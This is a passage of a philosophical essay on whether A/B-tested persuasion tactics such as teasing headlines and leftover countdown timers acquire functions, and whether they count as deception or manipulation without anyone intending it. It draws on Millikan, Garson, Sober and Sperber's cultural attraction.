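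An item can have a function even if it usually fails to perform it. Eaton cites a survey in which only one paper clip in ten was ever used to hold papers together, and notes that most shotgun pellets hit nothing. Nearly 99 in 100 viewers didn't click on Upworthy's best headline about the girl and the cartoons. The headline could still have had the function of drawing clicks, as long as earlier headlines of the same form had drawn them often enough for people to copy those headlines.

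Millikan distinguishes two kinds of failure. An item can be malformed, like a mispronounced word or a teasing headline to which an editor has added the missing fact. An item can also be well formed but fail because the conditions that helped its ancestors are gone. When Facebook began to demote clickbait, even well-made clickbait headlines lost much of their audience. Failure in this sense is not necessarily bad, since readers are better off when a manipulative headline doesn't fool them.

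Because function depends on history, an exact double of a functional item can lack its function. Millikan imagines molecules forming an exact copy of you by chance. The double's heart would pump, but pumping would not be its function, because it has no ancestors. Many philosophers find this hard to accept. Millikan replies that nothing so complex arises by chance, but headlines are much simpler than hearts. A software fault could cut a headline short and happen to leave an effective tease. On Millikan's theory, the shortened headline would have no function as a tease on its first day, however many people clicked on it. It could acquire one only through what happened afterwards.

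### The argument for tactics

We can now state the case for saying that unplanned tactics have functions:

1. People copy tactics from earlier ones.
2. The earlier ones had a certain effect, such as drawing more clicks.
3. People copied them because they had that effect.
4. If an item has a history like this, the effect is its direct proper function.

The effect is therefore the tactic's function, whatever anyone intended. It isn't yet clear which effect this is. A headline that draws clicks by exploiting curiosity has at least two effects that could be its function, and the next section discusses how to choose between them.

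Millikan would probably accept much of this. In *On the rumored takeover by the genes and the Memes*, she lists techniques among the things that spread because people copy them, along with tunes, proverbs and fashions. But each premise is true of only some tactics.

### Winners that nobody copies

The winner of a test isn't always copied. In Yahoo's old system, the winning headline stayed with its article until the article disappeared. If no later headline borrowed anything from it, its success did not give anything a direct function. The headline may still have descended from earlier ones, because a new sentence can use a familiar form, such as an unexplained "she". Premise 1 is therefore true more often of tactics than of variants.

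Yahoo's servers showed the winning headline to every later visitor because earlier visitors had clicked on it, so those later displays might be considered its descendants. They come close to meeting Millikan's conditions, but the servers produced each one from the same stored text, not from an earlier display. Origgi and Sperber point out that "reproduction" can mean either copying or repeatedly producing the same kind of thing, as a factory does with a mould. Yahoo's displays are reproductions only in the second, looser sense.

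Some tactics look alike but have no common ancestor. A hundred designers might each move the "reject" button to a second screen to make a page look tidier, without copying anyone, and their hidden buttons would not form a lineage.

People sometimes learn from examples without reproducing any of them, which falls between copying and independent invention. Origgi and Sperber discuss children learning to speak. Two children in the same town hear largely different sentences, and most of what they later say will be new. They still end up with nearly the same grammar and vocabulary, not by copying sentences but because they draw similar conclusions from different evidence. In Origgi and Sperber's view, a word can still have a *direct cultural function*, which is the effect of its earlier uses that has led people to keep using it.

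Copywriters often learn in this way. Someone who has read fifty teasing headlines may learn to write a new one that doesn't resemble any single one of them. If she writes it because teasing headlines have drawn clicks, it can have a direct cultural function without being a copy. This makes premise 1 easier to satisfy but premise 3 harder to check, since headlines may resemble each other partly because writers' minds work alike (see the later section on cultural attraction).

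### Luck and habit

Premise 2 is false if a tactic won its test by luck, as rounded buttons probably did in a small test reported by a marketing journal. The rounded buttons may well have received more clicks, but probably not because of their shape. A shop that copied them was responding to the report rather than to a real effect. On Millikan's conditions, such buttons do not have the direct function of raising clicks. They may still have it as a derived function, since the shop's owner wanted them to raise clicks.

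Premise 3 is false if people repeat a line out of habit or politeness, as fundraisers probably do with "please". If the word has a function there, it is to be polite, not to raise money.

The script at National Cash Register competed with rivals only as a whole. If it caused the rise in sales, it could have acquired the function of selling cash registers. But once every salesman used the same words, no single sentence had a rival, so Millikan's condition about rivals supports a function for the script but not for every line in it.

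The "because" in premise 3 is causal, so nobody has to be aware of the effect. If writers reproduced negative words because headlines containing them had won slightly more tests, the function of those words would be to draw clicks, even if no editor or writer had noticed the pattern. The words would still have that function if the company sincerely said it had never thought about them.

A tactic can also have a function without driving out all its rivals. In an earlier example, headlines that withheld facts spread only until readers tired of them. Millikan discusses similar biological traits, which are an advantage only while they are rare enough. Their presence still depends on their effect. She suggests we might say such a trait has its function only when it is rare, but sees no point in insisting on a precise rule.

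A tactic's effect can also fade. Suppose the subject line "Hey" once made many supporters open an email because it looked like a message from a friend. Supporters eventually learn to recognise it, but campaigns keep using it. Millikan thinks it would be confusing to say that something has a function it can no longer perform, and finds it sensible to count only effects it still sometimes has. On this view, "Hey" keeps its function only as long as it still fools a few people.

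A tactic's function may also change while its words stay the same. Eaton's example is the basset hound, which people bred to track small game, and whose long ears helped trap scent. Most American owners no longer hunt with bassets, and breeders now keep the ears long because people find them cute, so being cute has become the ears' function. If campaigns came to prefer "Hey" only because it fits on a phone screen, that would become its function.

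Premise 3 is usually the hardest to establish. A randomised test can show that a tactic has an effect, but we also need evidence that people kept or copied the tactic because of that effect. The study of political emails in the 2020 election comes fairly close to providing this evidence, since it showed that campaigns used A/B tests to refine their manipulative subject lines. The study of 40 million news headlines does not, because the researchers had no click figures.

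### Does fitness make sense for a headline?

Premise 4 applies to culture a theory that works well for organs. Beth Preston doubts that it can be applied unchanged. In *Biological and cultural proper functions in comparative perspective*, she argues that adapting a biological theory to artifacts requires finding cultural counterparts for its concepts. In her view, selection does not pick out proper functions correctly, and fitness has no cultural counterpart. She recommends examining how people reproduce and use things instead.

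Her point about fitness is serious. An animal's fitness is, roughly, its ability to survive and leave offspring, which depends largely on what the animal itself does. People make all of a headline's copies, and their reasons can include a persuasive seminar, a convenient template or admiration for Upworthy. We can count the copies and call the result "fitness", as we did with the Price equation, but we can't tell from the count alone what the headline did that led people to copy it.

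However, Millikan's three conditions for a direct function don't mention fitness. They require only that people copied earlier items because of what those items did. Preston's advice to study reproduction and use would have us look for much the same thing. Her objection applies mainly to the further requirement that an item's ancestors beat their rivals. This requirement is easy to apply to an A/B test, because we know which variants competed and which one the firm kept, but with a sales script it may be impossible to say what the rivals were or whether anyone dropped them for selling less.

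Another worry is that premise 4 implies that too many things have functions. The philosopher Schaffner imagined a machine that duplicates any ball bearing that falls into one of its gaps. Smooth bearings fall in more often, so they become more common. The new smooth bearings are copies, and they exist because earlier ones were smooth enough to fall into the gaps, but it seems wrong to say that their smoothness has a function. Testing software is similar enough to this machine to raise the same doubt. The obvious difference is that people build testing software to find profitable designs, whereas Schaffner's machine duplicates more smooth bearings only by accident. This difference matters to a derived function, but it is less clear why it should matter to a direct one.

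### Outlasting rivals without being copied

Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, argues that an item can have a function without being copied, as long as it has outlasted its rivals because of something it did. He calls this *differential retention*.

Garson's main example is the brain of a kitten with one eye covered from birth. Over the next few months, most of the neurons in its visual cortex come to respond only to the open eye. The connections from the open eye must be driving out the others, because if both eyes are covered, the unused connections from both survive. Garson holds that the surviving connections have a new function, which is to do whatever allowed them to outlast the rest, even though connections between neurons don't have offspring.

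Garson gives three reasons for accepting a theory like Millikan's: it separates functions from accidents, explains why an item exists, and allows for malfunction. He argues that a history of outlasting rivals does all three just as well as a history of copying, so someone who accepts the theory on these grounds has no good reason to require copying.

This would help with the test winners that nobody copies. At the search company with the tiny "Sponsored" labels, for example, the smallest size outlasted the others because it drew the most clicks. All three of Garson's reasons apply. Drawing clicks explains why the tiny print is there, whereas saving a little space on the screen is an accidental benefit. If every user had sharp eyes and ignored the advertisements, the print would fail to perform its function.

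Critics object that Garson's theory would give functions to rocks. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones because they are hard, yet nobody thinks their function is to be hard. In a later paper, Garson replies that functions arise only in a *population*, which he defines as a group of items of the same type that affect one another's prospects by using the same resources. Rocks on a beach don't use up anything that other rocks need, so they don't form a population. Garson added the requirement of shared resources after critics imagined rocks smashing into each other as they roll down a mountain. Those rocks affect each other's survival but don't share a resource.

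The variants in a test meet this condition fairly easily, because they compete for one place on the page. With a bandit algorithm, they also compete for visitors throughout the test. A button that has been on a website for ten years without any competition does not meet the condition, because it has not outlasted any alternative. On Garson's account, its age alone gives it no function.

Garson presented his theory as an account of biological functions and said that it didn't need to fit artifacts. Applying it to web pages therefore goes beyond what he set out to defend, although the later paper suggests that some social institutions may acquire functions by outlasting others.

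Derived functions can also account for uncopied winners while keeping Millikan's requirement. Garson discusses an argument by Brandon Conley, who points out that derived functions can already cover the connections in a brain, because an evolved mechanism produces those connections to do a certain job. Testing software likewise has the function of finding designs that raise the metric, and it performs this function by keeping a particular design. The tiny print then has a derived function, much like the chameleon's brown skin.

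Garson considers this unnecessary. For many tests, his account and Millikan's agree that the winner has the function of raising the metric. They disagree about cases in which nobody set up a test. Suppose two stalls sell souvenirs in the same square, and one has a price board that tourists often misread to the owner's advantage, though he has never noticed. The other stall, whose board is clear, loses its customers to him and closes. On Garson's account, the confusing board may have acquired a function by outlasting the clear one. On Millikan's, it has only the function its owner intended, displaying the prices, unless somebody copies it because it brings in money.

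### The maker's intention

Many people would say that this history is irrelevant, because an artifact's function is whatever its maker intended it to do. This view is known as *intentionalism*. Eaton quotes the philosopher Valerie Hardcastle, who says that to find out what a microwave oven is for, we only have to ask the engineers. For an intentionalist, a teasing headline could have the function of getting clicks, because its writer wanted clicks, but not the function of exploiting curiosity unless somebody had intended that.

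Eaton thinks it would take "magic or something like it" to transfer a goal from the maker's mind into an object. This objection is unfair to intentionalists, whose view doesn't require anything to be transferred into the object. A vase can be a wedding present because of what the giver intended, even though the intention has left no trace in the vase.

Eaton also shows that many inventions began as accidents. Frank Epperson left a fruit drink with a stick in it outside on a freezing night, and it froze into the first popsicle. Someone trying to make a refrigerant produced Teflon. But an intentionalist can say that these things got their functions later, when somebody noticed what they were good for and decided to make more.

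The phonograph is a better example. Thomas Edison expected people to use it for dictation, talking books, speaking clocks and recording the last words of the dying. Music was almost an afterthought, and he resisted that use when he entered the phonograph business a decade later. The public wanted music, so manufacturers tried out different discs, drives and arms and kept those that played it best. Playing music became the phonograph's function, though Edison had planned other uses. Still, later manufacturers and customers did intend phonographs to play music, so this example refutes only the view that the inventor's intention determines a device's function.

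Refuting intentionalism altogether requires a function that nobody has ever intended. In *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function*, Artiga gives the example of a totem pole, which can strengthen a group's sense of identity without anyone in the group intending it to. Sociologists call this a *latent function*. An intentionalist could answer that it is merely a useful effect, which may be right for some totem poles. But if groups kept making the poles because of that effect, calling it a mere effect leaves out part of the reason the poles exist. The same goes for headlines. Editors wanted clicks from the plain headlines as well as the teasing ones, so that intention can't explain why the teasing ones became common.

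Artiga believes that histories of copying can't explain every function either. The first zipper had a function before there were any others, and people wear amulets against the evil eye although no amulet has ever warded it off. Derived functions seem to explain both examples, since the inventor made the zipper to fasten clothes and people make amulets for protection. Millikan allows that something may be unable to perform its derived function.

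Artiga's own theory combines the two approaches. An effect is clearly an artifact's function when people have reproduced the artifact because of that effect and somebody in control of the artifact also intends it. Drawing clicks meets both conditions for a headline form that publishers copied for its clicks. If the form draws clicks by exploiting curiosity and nobody knows this, then exploiting curiosity meets only the first condition and would presumably be a marginal case. This seems a fair way to describe an unplanned tactic, provided "marginal" isn't taken to mean "unimportant", since the tactic would have the same history of copying and the same effect on readers if somebody had intended it.

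Eaton accepts that makers are often right about what their products are for, because they usually do the selecting and know what they are looking for. This is much less true of tested tactics. When readers' clicks determine which of two headlines wins, the writer may know no more than anyone else about why it won.

### One script with two functions

An item can have a direct function and a derived function at the same time. In Origgi and Sperber's example, a word's direct function is to convey the meaning that has kept people using it across many conversations. When someone uses the word as a metaphor, it has a different, derived function on that occasion. The two functions can conflict. Garson reports that Millikan discusses requests like "pass the salt", whose direct function is to get the listener to pass the salt. A person who says it sarcastically may want the opposite.

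Sales scripts can contain the same kind of conflict. Suppose telephone companies copied the line "Before I close your account, may I ask what went wrong?" from one another because callers who stopped to explain often ended up staying. The line's direct function is then to keep customers from leaving. A new employee reads it from her screen and thinks the company wants to fix its faults. She means to close the account as soon as she has written down the answer. When she says the line, it has the derived function of finding out what went wrong.

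If the caller explains the problem and then leaves, the employee has done what she intended, but the line has failed at its direct function. If he starts to explain, feels awkward and decides to stay, the line has worked on him as it did on earlier callers, although the employee never wanted it to. Asking her what she intended would reveal the derived function but not the direct one.

A speaker can also give an innocent line a manipulative function for a single conversation. Shopkeepers have presumably passed on "How are you today?" because customers like a friendly greeting, but a swindler can say it to lower a customer's guard.

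*Purposes, Parts, and Persons* (2020) argues that people's intentions are purposeful in their own right, and that Millikan's derived functions can't fully account for them. If so, the employee's purpose is more than a derived function like that of the chameleon's skin, but it still conflicts with the function the line got from its history.

Garson thinks it is useful for a theory of function to reveal conflicts like this, though some philosophers regard them as a defect in the theory. One of his examples is the brain's reward system, which evolved to make animals pursue food and sex but can, through learning, make them pursue cocaine at the expense of both. At the telephone company, the conflict would end if the employee found out why callers who explain themselves tend to stay, and began to use the line for that reason. The direct and derived functions would then be the same, and her use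 of the tactic would be planned.

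## Whether the function is to manipulate or only to sell

Suppose a shop's website shows a 15-minute countdown beside each customer's basket. At first it is accurate, because the shop holds the goods for 15 minutes and then releases them. The warehouse later stops reserving goods, but nobody removes the timer, which restarts whenever it reaches zero. A designer tests the page without the timer and sales fall, so the shop keeps it. Other shops copy it, and nobody at any of the shops asks why it works.

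This leftover timer is an unplanned tactic that misleads customers about a deadline and increases sales. A sceptic could say that its function is only to sell and that misleading customers is a side effect. To answer the sceptic, we need to know which of the timer's properties made it succeed.

### Selection for and selection of

*On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction* (Artiga, 2011) describes a child's toy that the philosopher Elliott Sober uses to illustrate the problem. The toy has three levels, and the holes in the upper floor are bigger than those in the lower one. A child puts in small red balls, medium blue balls and large yellow balls, and shakes the toy. The small red balls end up at the bottom. There has been selection *of* red balls and *of* small balls, but selection *for* smallness only, because the balls fell through the holes due to their size.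 A small green ball would also have fallen through, but a large red one would not.

*Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* (Sober 2010) defines a trait as selected for if having it causes organisms to reproduce more successfully. Sober was replying to Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini, who argued that natural selection has no mind and so can't favour one of two traits that always occur together. The same worry applies to testing software, which counts sales and can't distinguish a misleading timer from one that is merely eye-catching. Sober answers that one trait can cause success even if nothing in the process detects this. Experimenters can find out which trait it is by separating them. A drinker who wonders whether the whisky or the ice is making him tipsy can try each without the other, and geneticists disable one of two linked genes at a time.

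### Would it have won if people had understood it?

For a sales tactic, the most informative thing to change is usually what the customers understand. The shop could test a third version of its page, with the same timer and a line saying that it restarts at zero and that the goods will still be available. Compare an honest discount of 20% that ends on Sunday. Here the added line says that the shop has cut the price to attract customers and will raise it again on Monday. Suppose the following shares of visitors buy something:

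| Version of the page | Timer | Discount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without the tactic | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| With the tactic | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| With the tactic and the explanation | 2.9% | 3.8% |

The timer and the discount raise sales equally, so the shop's ordinary test can't distinguish them. But the timer loses its advantage once customers know the deadline is false, so it had been winning because they believed it. The discount keeps its advantage even when customers understand it, because a lower price is a reason to buy. Only the timer, then, was selected for misleading people.

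A careful shop would also test an irrelevant line of the same length, in case any extra text puts people off. The results would apply to today's customers, but the timer's function depends on earlier customers, who may have been easier to fool.

The result could also fall in between. If 3.4% of visitors bought when the page explained the timer, the timer would still have won, perhaps because it draws attention to the basket, but more than half of its original advantage would have come from misleading people. By Sober's definition, this would still be selection for misleading people, because a trait can cause success without being the only cause. It is therefore better to ask how much of its advantage a tactic loses when people understand it than only whether it would still have won.

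Everything else has to stay the same. Artiga points out that Sober's method changes the balls but not the toy or the shaking. If customers had understood timers, the shop might have found another trick, but that is irrelevant to why this timer won.

### The case for "only to sell"

The sceptic can use the same method to argue the other way. The shop would have dropped the timer if it had misled people without increasing sales, and would have kept it if it had increased sales just as much without misleading anybody. So the shop seems to have selected the timer for increasing sales, and the misleading seems to have been incidental.

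Goode and Griffiths, whose work Artiga discusses, found a similar argument in biology and showed that it proves too much. A polar bear's thick coat is warm and heavy. A heavy coat that wasn't warm would not have spread, but a warm coat that wasn't heavy would have, so there was selection for warmth, which seems right. But the same reasoning can be applied to warmth and usefulness for the bear's survival and reproduction. A warm coat that was no use would not have spread, but a useful coat that wasn't warm would have. It would follow that there was never any selection for warmth, or for any other particular trait of any animal, but only for usefulness. The sceptic's argument would likewise give every successful sales tactic the same function, whether it was a false deadline or a real discount.

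Goode and Griffiths conclude that warmth and usefulness belong to different levels of explanation and don't compete. Artiga rejects this, because a coat can be warm without being useful, whereas a ball can't be red without being coloured. He argues instead, in a debate about what frogs' brains represent, that such arguments fail because Sober's method separates causes from things that merely accompany them, so it can't choose between two properties that were both causes. The timer misled customers, and that led them to buy. Both facts help explain why the shop kept it, so the method gives us no reason to say that the timer's function is *only* to sell.

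It also gives us no reason to say that the function is only to mislead. Garson has suggested that in such chains a thing's function is its nearest relevant effect. The heart's function is then to beat, and the circulation of the blood is a result. Misleading comes before selling, so by this rule the timer's function is to mislead. But the timer has to show falling numbers before it can mislead anyone, and calling that its function would be unhelpful. It seems more accurate to say that the timer's function is to sell by misleading people, and that the discount's function, if shops copy it because it works, is to sell by offering a lower price.

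### Influences that survive being understood

Comparing sales with and without an explanation works best for hidden influences. Some philosophers think all manipulation is hidden. Alan Strudler, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes influence that works "only because the person is unaware of that chain" of events leading to it. He presents this as enough to make an influence manipulative, but not as a complete definition.

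He was right not to go further, because manipulation is sometimes overt, as Klenk argues in *(Online) manipulation*. People usually notice when somebody is nagging them or making them feel guilty. Suppose the button for refusing a health newsletter reads "No thanks, I don't care about my family". Every reader can see what the publisher is doing, and some will still feel too guilty to press the button. Explaining the tactic to them might not change the number of subscribers. To find out whether the guilt increases subscriptions, the publisher would have to compare the button with one that says only "No thanks".

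Teasing headlines are similar. Readers of Upworthy's "But It Still Crushed Me" could see that the headline left something out. If the site had admitted that it was holding back the ending to get clicks, many would presumably have clicked anyway. This suggests the headline didn't depend on a false belief, but it might still have exploited readers who couldn't resist it and regretted the time they spent. If a tactic stops working once people understand it, it was probably misleading them or at least hiding something, but a tactic that keeps working may still be manipulative in some other way.

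### Deceiving people without meaning to

The leftover timer may count as deceptive even though nobody at the shop meant to deceive anyone. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, propose that something is deceptive if it has the function of misinforming someone, or of keeping them from learning something, and succeeds. The function can come from a person's intention, as with a lie, or from selection. For example, some female fireflies imitate the mating flashes of another species and eat the males that respond, presumably without intending to mislead them.

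The first condition distinguishes deception from error. A monkey that gives an alarm call because it wrongly thinks a predator is near misinforms the others. But monkeys make these calls because earlier calls were accurate often enough to be useful. The leftover timer also began as an error. In the week after the warehouse stopped reserving goods, the timer misled customers only because nobody had thought to remove it. Misleading customers became its function later, when shops kept and copied it because misleading them increased sales. The second condition means that a timer deceives nobody if every customer sees through it.

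For Artiga and Paternotte, deception doesn't require the deceiver to gain or the victim to lose, since people tell white lies that benefit the listener. A false deadline would therefore be deceptive even if it hurried a customer into a purchase she was happy with.

People can also know that a practice works without knowing why. Women in Renaissance Venice enlarged their pupils with belladonna extract because large pupils were thought beautiful. Pupils also widen when people look at someone who attracts them sexually, so men may have been responding to what looked like desire. If this is why the practice lasted, the women were misleading men without realising it. Defenders of functional accounts call such behaviour *deceptive* but not *deceitful*, because the women didn't intend to mislead. The timer's owner likewise knows that it increases sales but not how.

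The belladonna story supports the account only weakly, because nobody knows whether the practice lasted for this reason. The argument also risks being circular if the only reason to call such cases deception is the account they are meant to support. Defenders reply that these cases also count as deception under rival theories of animal deception. But those theories don't require intention either, so the reply is unlikely to persuade anyone who thinks human deception requires it.

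Another objection is that deception can't last long enough to have a function, because victims learn to see through it. Artiga and Paternotte answer that a trait can have a function without being permanent or universal. A society where everyone lied might collapse, but some lying seems to have existed in every society. False timers could likewise last if enough of the deadlines people see are real.

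### Manipulation as influence that is there because it works

Deception is only part of manipulation, as the guilt-inducing button shows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also quotes a broader definition by Anne Barnhill that doesn't mention intention. Under this definition, manipulating someone roughly means directly influencing her beliefs, desires or emotions so that they fall short of what they should be, typically in a way that isn't in her interest.

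A definition like this can count accidental influence as manipulation. In Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, the philosophers Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson give the example of Daniel, who suddenly wants to get drunk and relive the early excitement of a former relationship. Another person has set off this desire in a way that bypasses his rational decision-making, but hasn't manipulated him.

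Pepp and colleagues want to exclude such accidents without requiring intention. They propose that a behaviour or feature is manipulative only if its tendency to have the influence partly explains why it occurs. They contrast a streak of mud that somebody mistakes for a crack with an advertising jingle. The mud isn't there because it looks like a crack, but advertisers play jingles because jingles tend to influence people. The leftover timer was there by accident in its first week, like the mud, but after it won a test, its tendency to influence people partly explained why it stayed, as with the jingle.

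Klenk similarly says in Cardiff University's *Rethinking Manipulation* that an influence can be non-accidental because somebody aims at it, as when a person shouts "Hold the door!", or because it has a function. He thinks many troubling online influences are of the second kind.

The condition has to specify the right influence, because shops also advertise honest discounts because they influence customers. Suppose a few customers misread "20% off" as "$20 off" and buy by mistake. The sign's tendency to sell explains why the shop displays it, but its tendency to confuse people doesn't, since the sign would have sold nearly as much without the confused customers. The sign is therefore not manipulative. The timer's tendency to mislead does help explain why the shop displays it, as the shop could confirm by testing the version with the added line.

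### Theories that require a manipulator

Other philosophers hold that manipulation depends on the manipulator's state of mind. Robert Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) defines it as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that apply to them, such as that a belief should be true or an emotion should suit the situation. According to Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories*, he later held that manipulators intend their victims to make a mistake. On either view, the owner of the leftover timer isn't manipulating anybody, because she wants customers to buy but doesn't know that they are mistaken about the deadline.

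A looser version would require only that the owner intend a state of mind that happens to be faulty. An owner who wanted customers to hurry because she sincerely thought stock was low would be manipulating them if her warehouse was full. This version counts honest mistakes as manipulation, and it still doesn't cover an owner who thinks only about sales.

In one of Noggle's examples, the psychologist B. F. Skinner's students supposedly agreed to pay attention only when he stepped towards the door, and soon had him lecturing from the hallway. If they had looked up only because the floor near the door creaked, Skinner might still have ended up in the hallway, but nobody would have manipulated him. Pepp and colleagues would agree, because the students' attention wouldn't have depended on its tendency to move him. Their view differs from Noggle's when something other than an intention, such as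 an A/B test, preserves an influence because it works.

Allen Wood argues that there can be manipulation without a manipulator. He also prefers to define words like "manipulation" by objective facts about a situation, without including a moral judgment. On his view, a customer could be manipulated by the timer even if nobody at the shop had done anything wrong.

Marcia Baron, by contrast, holds that manipulation requires a guilty state of mind, although recklessness about the means is enough. Someone who accepts her requirement can reply to Wood that the customer fell for a misleading design but nobody manipulated her, just as nobody pushed a person who slips on ice. Wood's side can answer that the timer, unlike the ice, is there because people fall for it. That seems a good reason to distinguish the timer from a natural hazard, but it doesn't show that anybody is guilty. Baron's requirement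 also means that, of two shops with identical timers, one could be manipulating its customers and the other not. An owner who suspected that her timer was misleading people and kept it anyway might be reckless, while one who had never thought about it probably wouldn't be.

Klenk's own theory puts less weight on what the manipulator knows. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks that people manipulate when they influence someone and disregard whether their method reveals reasons to that person. An owner who looks only at sales figures fits this description even if she has no idea how her timer works. So does an owner who chooses an honest discount only because it sells more, even though the discount gives her customers a reason to buy. The theory may therefore be better at describing how a shop chooses its tactics than at identifying which tactics are manipulative.

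In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk distinguishes manipulative behaviour from *manipulated* behaviour, which he defines as behaviour explained by an injustice. On this definition, a customer's purchase could be manipulated even if nobody acted manipulatively. We would still have to decide whether the false deadline was an injustice, and people who disagree about the owner's guilt may disagree about that too.

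Part of this dispute is about how to use the word "manipulation", but the choice of definition has practical consequences. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* compares definitions of manipulation to searchlights, because each brings some influences into view and leaves others in the dark. A company that looked only for intended tricks would ask its designers what they had meant to do and miss the leftover timer, while a company that looked at how its designs work would test the timer on customers. Barnhill suggests that for many practical purposes we don't need to agree on a definition and can instead ask which feature of an influence people object to and whether that feature is a problem. With the timer, people object to the false deadline, and that objection doesn't depend on whether anyone intended it.

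### How much history manipulation needs

Pepp and colleagues' condition is weaker than requiring the tactic to have a direct proper function in Millikan's sense, which depends on a history of copying. A timer that wins one test and that nobody copies meets their condition, because its tendency to mislead already explains why it is still on the page. Suppose the timer fools one customer on Monday, a rival shop copies it on Wednesday, and the original fools another customer on Friday. It would be strange to say that only Friday's customer was manipulated, as a copying requirement would imply.

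Pepp and colleagues' condition already rules out luck without requiring a full function, because a design that won its test by chance has no real *tendency* to influence people. Functions are more useful for describing failure. Suppose a programmer copies the timer badly, so that it shows zero all day and misleads nobody. On Millikan's theory, it can still have the function of misleading customers. We need something like this idea to call the broken timer a failed piece of manipulation, but we can call a working timer manipulative without it.

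Artiga and Paternotte favour a less demanding account of function, taken from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which a thing's function is whatever explains why selection has maintained it in the recent past. This suits websites, where a design's function can change quickly. The timer once showed customers how long the shop would hold their goods, but that no longer explains why it is there. Artiga and Paternotte admit that there may be no principled way to say how recent the history must be. A timer that won a test last year and has stayed up since out of habit is therefore a borderline case.

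Even the weakest of these conditions excludes some misleading timers. Suppose another shop also stops reserving goods and forgets to remove its timer, but never tests its page. Its customers believe the same false deadline, but they are misled by an oversight rather than manipulated. If the shop later tests the timer and keeps it because it increases sales, the timer becomes manipulative without any change in its design. The distinction won't matter much to a customer who wants her money back, but it matters more to someone predicting which false statements will build up on shopping websites, because oversights can help or hurt sales and testing tends to preserve the ones that help.

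## Spread without selection: cultural attraction

The argument that unplanned tactics have a function assumes that a tactic is common today because earlier uses of it worked. The anthropologist Dan Sperber explains much of culture differently. In his view, people rarely copy what they see or hear. They keep part of it, fill in the rest from what they already know and expect, and produce their own version. If most people fill the gaps in the same way, their versions will grow alike, even if no version is more successful than any other. Sperber calls the forms they drift towards *attractors*, and the process *cultural attraction*.

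Sperber thinks other theories of culture wrongly treat copying as the normal case. In *Explaining Culture*, as quoted in *Historicizing the liberal antiracism of Cultural Evolution*, he objects that they "consider alterations in transmission as accidents". Mercier (2014), in *Toward The Seamless Integration Of The Sciences*, retells one of Sperber's examples. Someone telling the story of Little Red Riding Hood forgets to say that the grandmother also comes out of the wolf's belly. If people only copied, later versions would also leave out her rescue, but a listener who retells the story will probably put it back, perhaps without noticing that it was missing.

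Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014), in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, accept that people copy some things. A child learning to tie her shoes does best to imitate exactly, whereas an experienced cook adapts a new recipe to his taste from the start. Learning a single word can involve both. A child can imitate the sound of "dog", but she has to work out for herself, perhaps from a remark about a terrier, that the word covers all dogs and no cats.

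Shared psychology can keep such guesses similar. Human colour vision makes one shade of red stand out, so children learning the word "red" converge on that shade rather than on the first red thing they see or an average of their examples. Colour vision helps less with "crimson" and "indigo", and people differ more about what those words mean.

Calling something an attractor describes a tendency but doesn't explain what causes it. *What are cultural attractors?* distinguishes three kinds of cause: how people reconstruct what they learn, what motivates them, and their surroundings. All three could affect headlines. For example, a writer may remember a story as a puzzle with an answer, want to amuse her colleagues, and use a web template that has room for a long sentence.

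### A model that includes selection

Claidière and colleagues represent these influences in a table they call an *evolutionary causal matrix*. Each row is a type of item that exists now, each column is a type that may exist at the next step, and each cell gives the average number of column items that one row item adds.

Their example is the word "data", which some English speakers pronounce "dar-ta" and others "day-ta". Each use of either pronunciation leads to five later uses of the same one. But each "dar-ta" also leads to four uses of "day-ta", because "day-ta" fits English speech better, while each "day-ta" leads to only 0.1 uses of "dar-ta". If "day-ta" starts with one use in a thousand, it makes up 44% of uses after one step and eventually levels off at 86%. Both pronunciations produce equally many copies of themselves, so "day-ta" spreads only because speakers who hear "dar-ta" often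 say "day-ta" instead.

Selection is the special case of attraction in which items affect almost only the numbers of their own type. If each item of type A leads to four more of type A, each item of type B leads to five more of type B, and few items of either type lead to the other, B takes over the population. Claidière and colleagues therefore ask how much of the attraction is due to selection, rather than whether attraction or selection explains a trend.

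The matrix can also include ideas in people's heads. Sperber (2001), in *Conceptual tools for a natural science of society and culture*, describes culture as chains in which public things, such as spoken words, cause thoughts, which cause more public things. In one matrix, everyone who remembers a folktale tells it to six people, and a listener has to hear it five times to remember it. Each memory of the tale thus produces 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 new memories, so the tale slowly spreads. Teasing headlines could spread the same way among writers who have each read dozens of them and never copied one.

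### Headlines that change in the retelling

Suppose again that 40% of headlines withhold the key fact, but that both kinds of headline now get equal clicks and serve equally often as models for new ones. Writers change some of them in the process. They turn 20% of the plain headlines into withholding ones, perhaps because a story with a secret seems better to them, and 5% of the withholding headlines into plain ones. The matrix is:

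| | New plain headlines | New withholding headlines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From each plain headline | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| From each withholding headline | 0.05 | 0.95 |

If s is the share of headlines that withhold, the share in the next round is

0.95s + 0.20(1 − s) = 0.20 + 0.75s

which takes it from 40% to 50%, then to 57.5% and 63%. It levels off at 80%, where the 5% of withholding headlines that become plain exactly balance the 20% of plain ones that go the other way.

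In the terms of the Price equation, the covariance is zero, because every headline leaves one successor. The transmission term is (0.6 × 0.20) − (0.4 × 0.05) = 0.10 in the first round. This is the same ten-point rise that selection produced in the earlier example, when withholding headlines got 50% more clicks. The two processes diverge only later:

| Round | Selection only | Rewriting only | Both |
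| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 57.5% |
| 2 | 60% | 57.5% | 70% |
| 3 | 69% | 63% | 78% |
| 10 | 97% | 78% | 89% |
| Eventually | 100% | 80% | 90% |

This calculation counts a withholding headline as the successor of the plain one it came from. If we counted only successors of the same kind, withholding headlines would leave 0.95 copies and plain ones 0.80, and we could call the difference selection. Whether to call it that is partly a choice of words, but clicks don't cause the difference in either case.

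### Evidence from chains, bloodletting and false news

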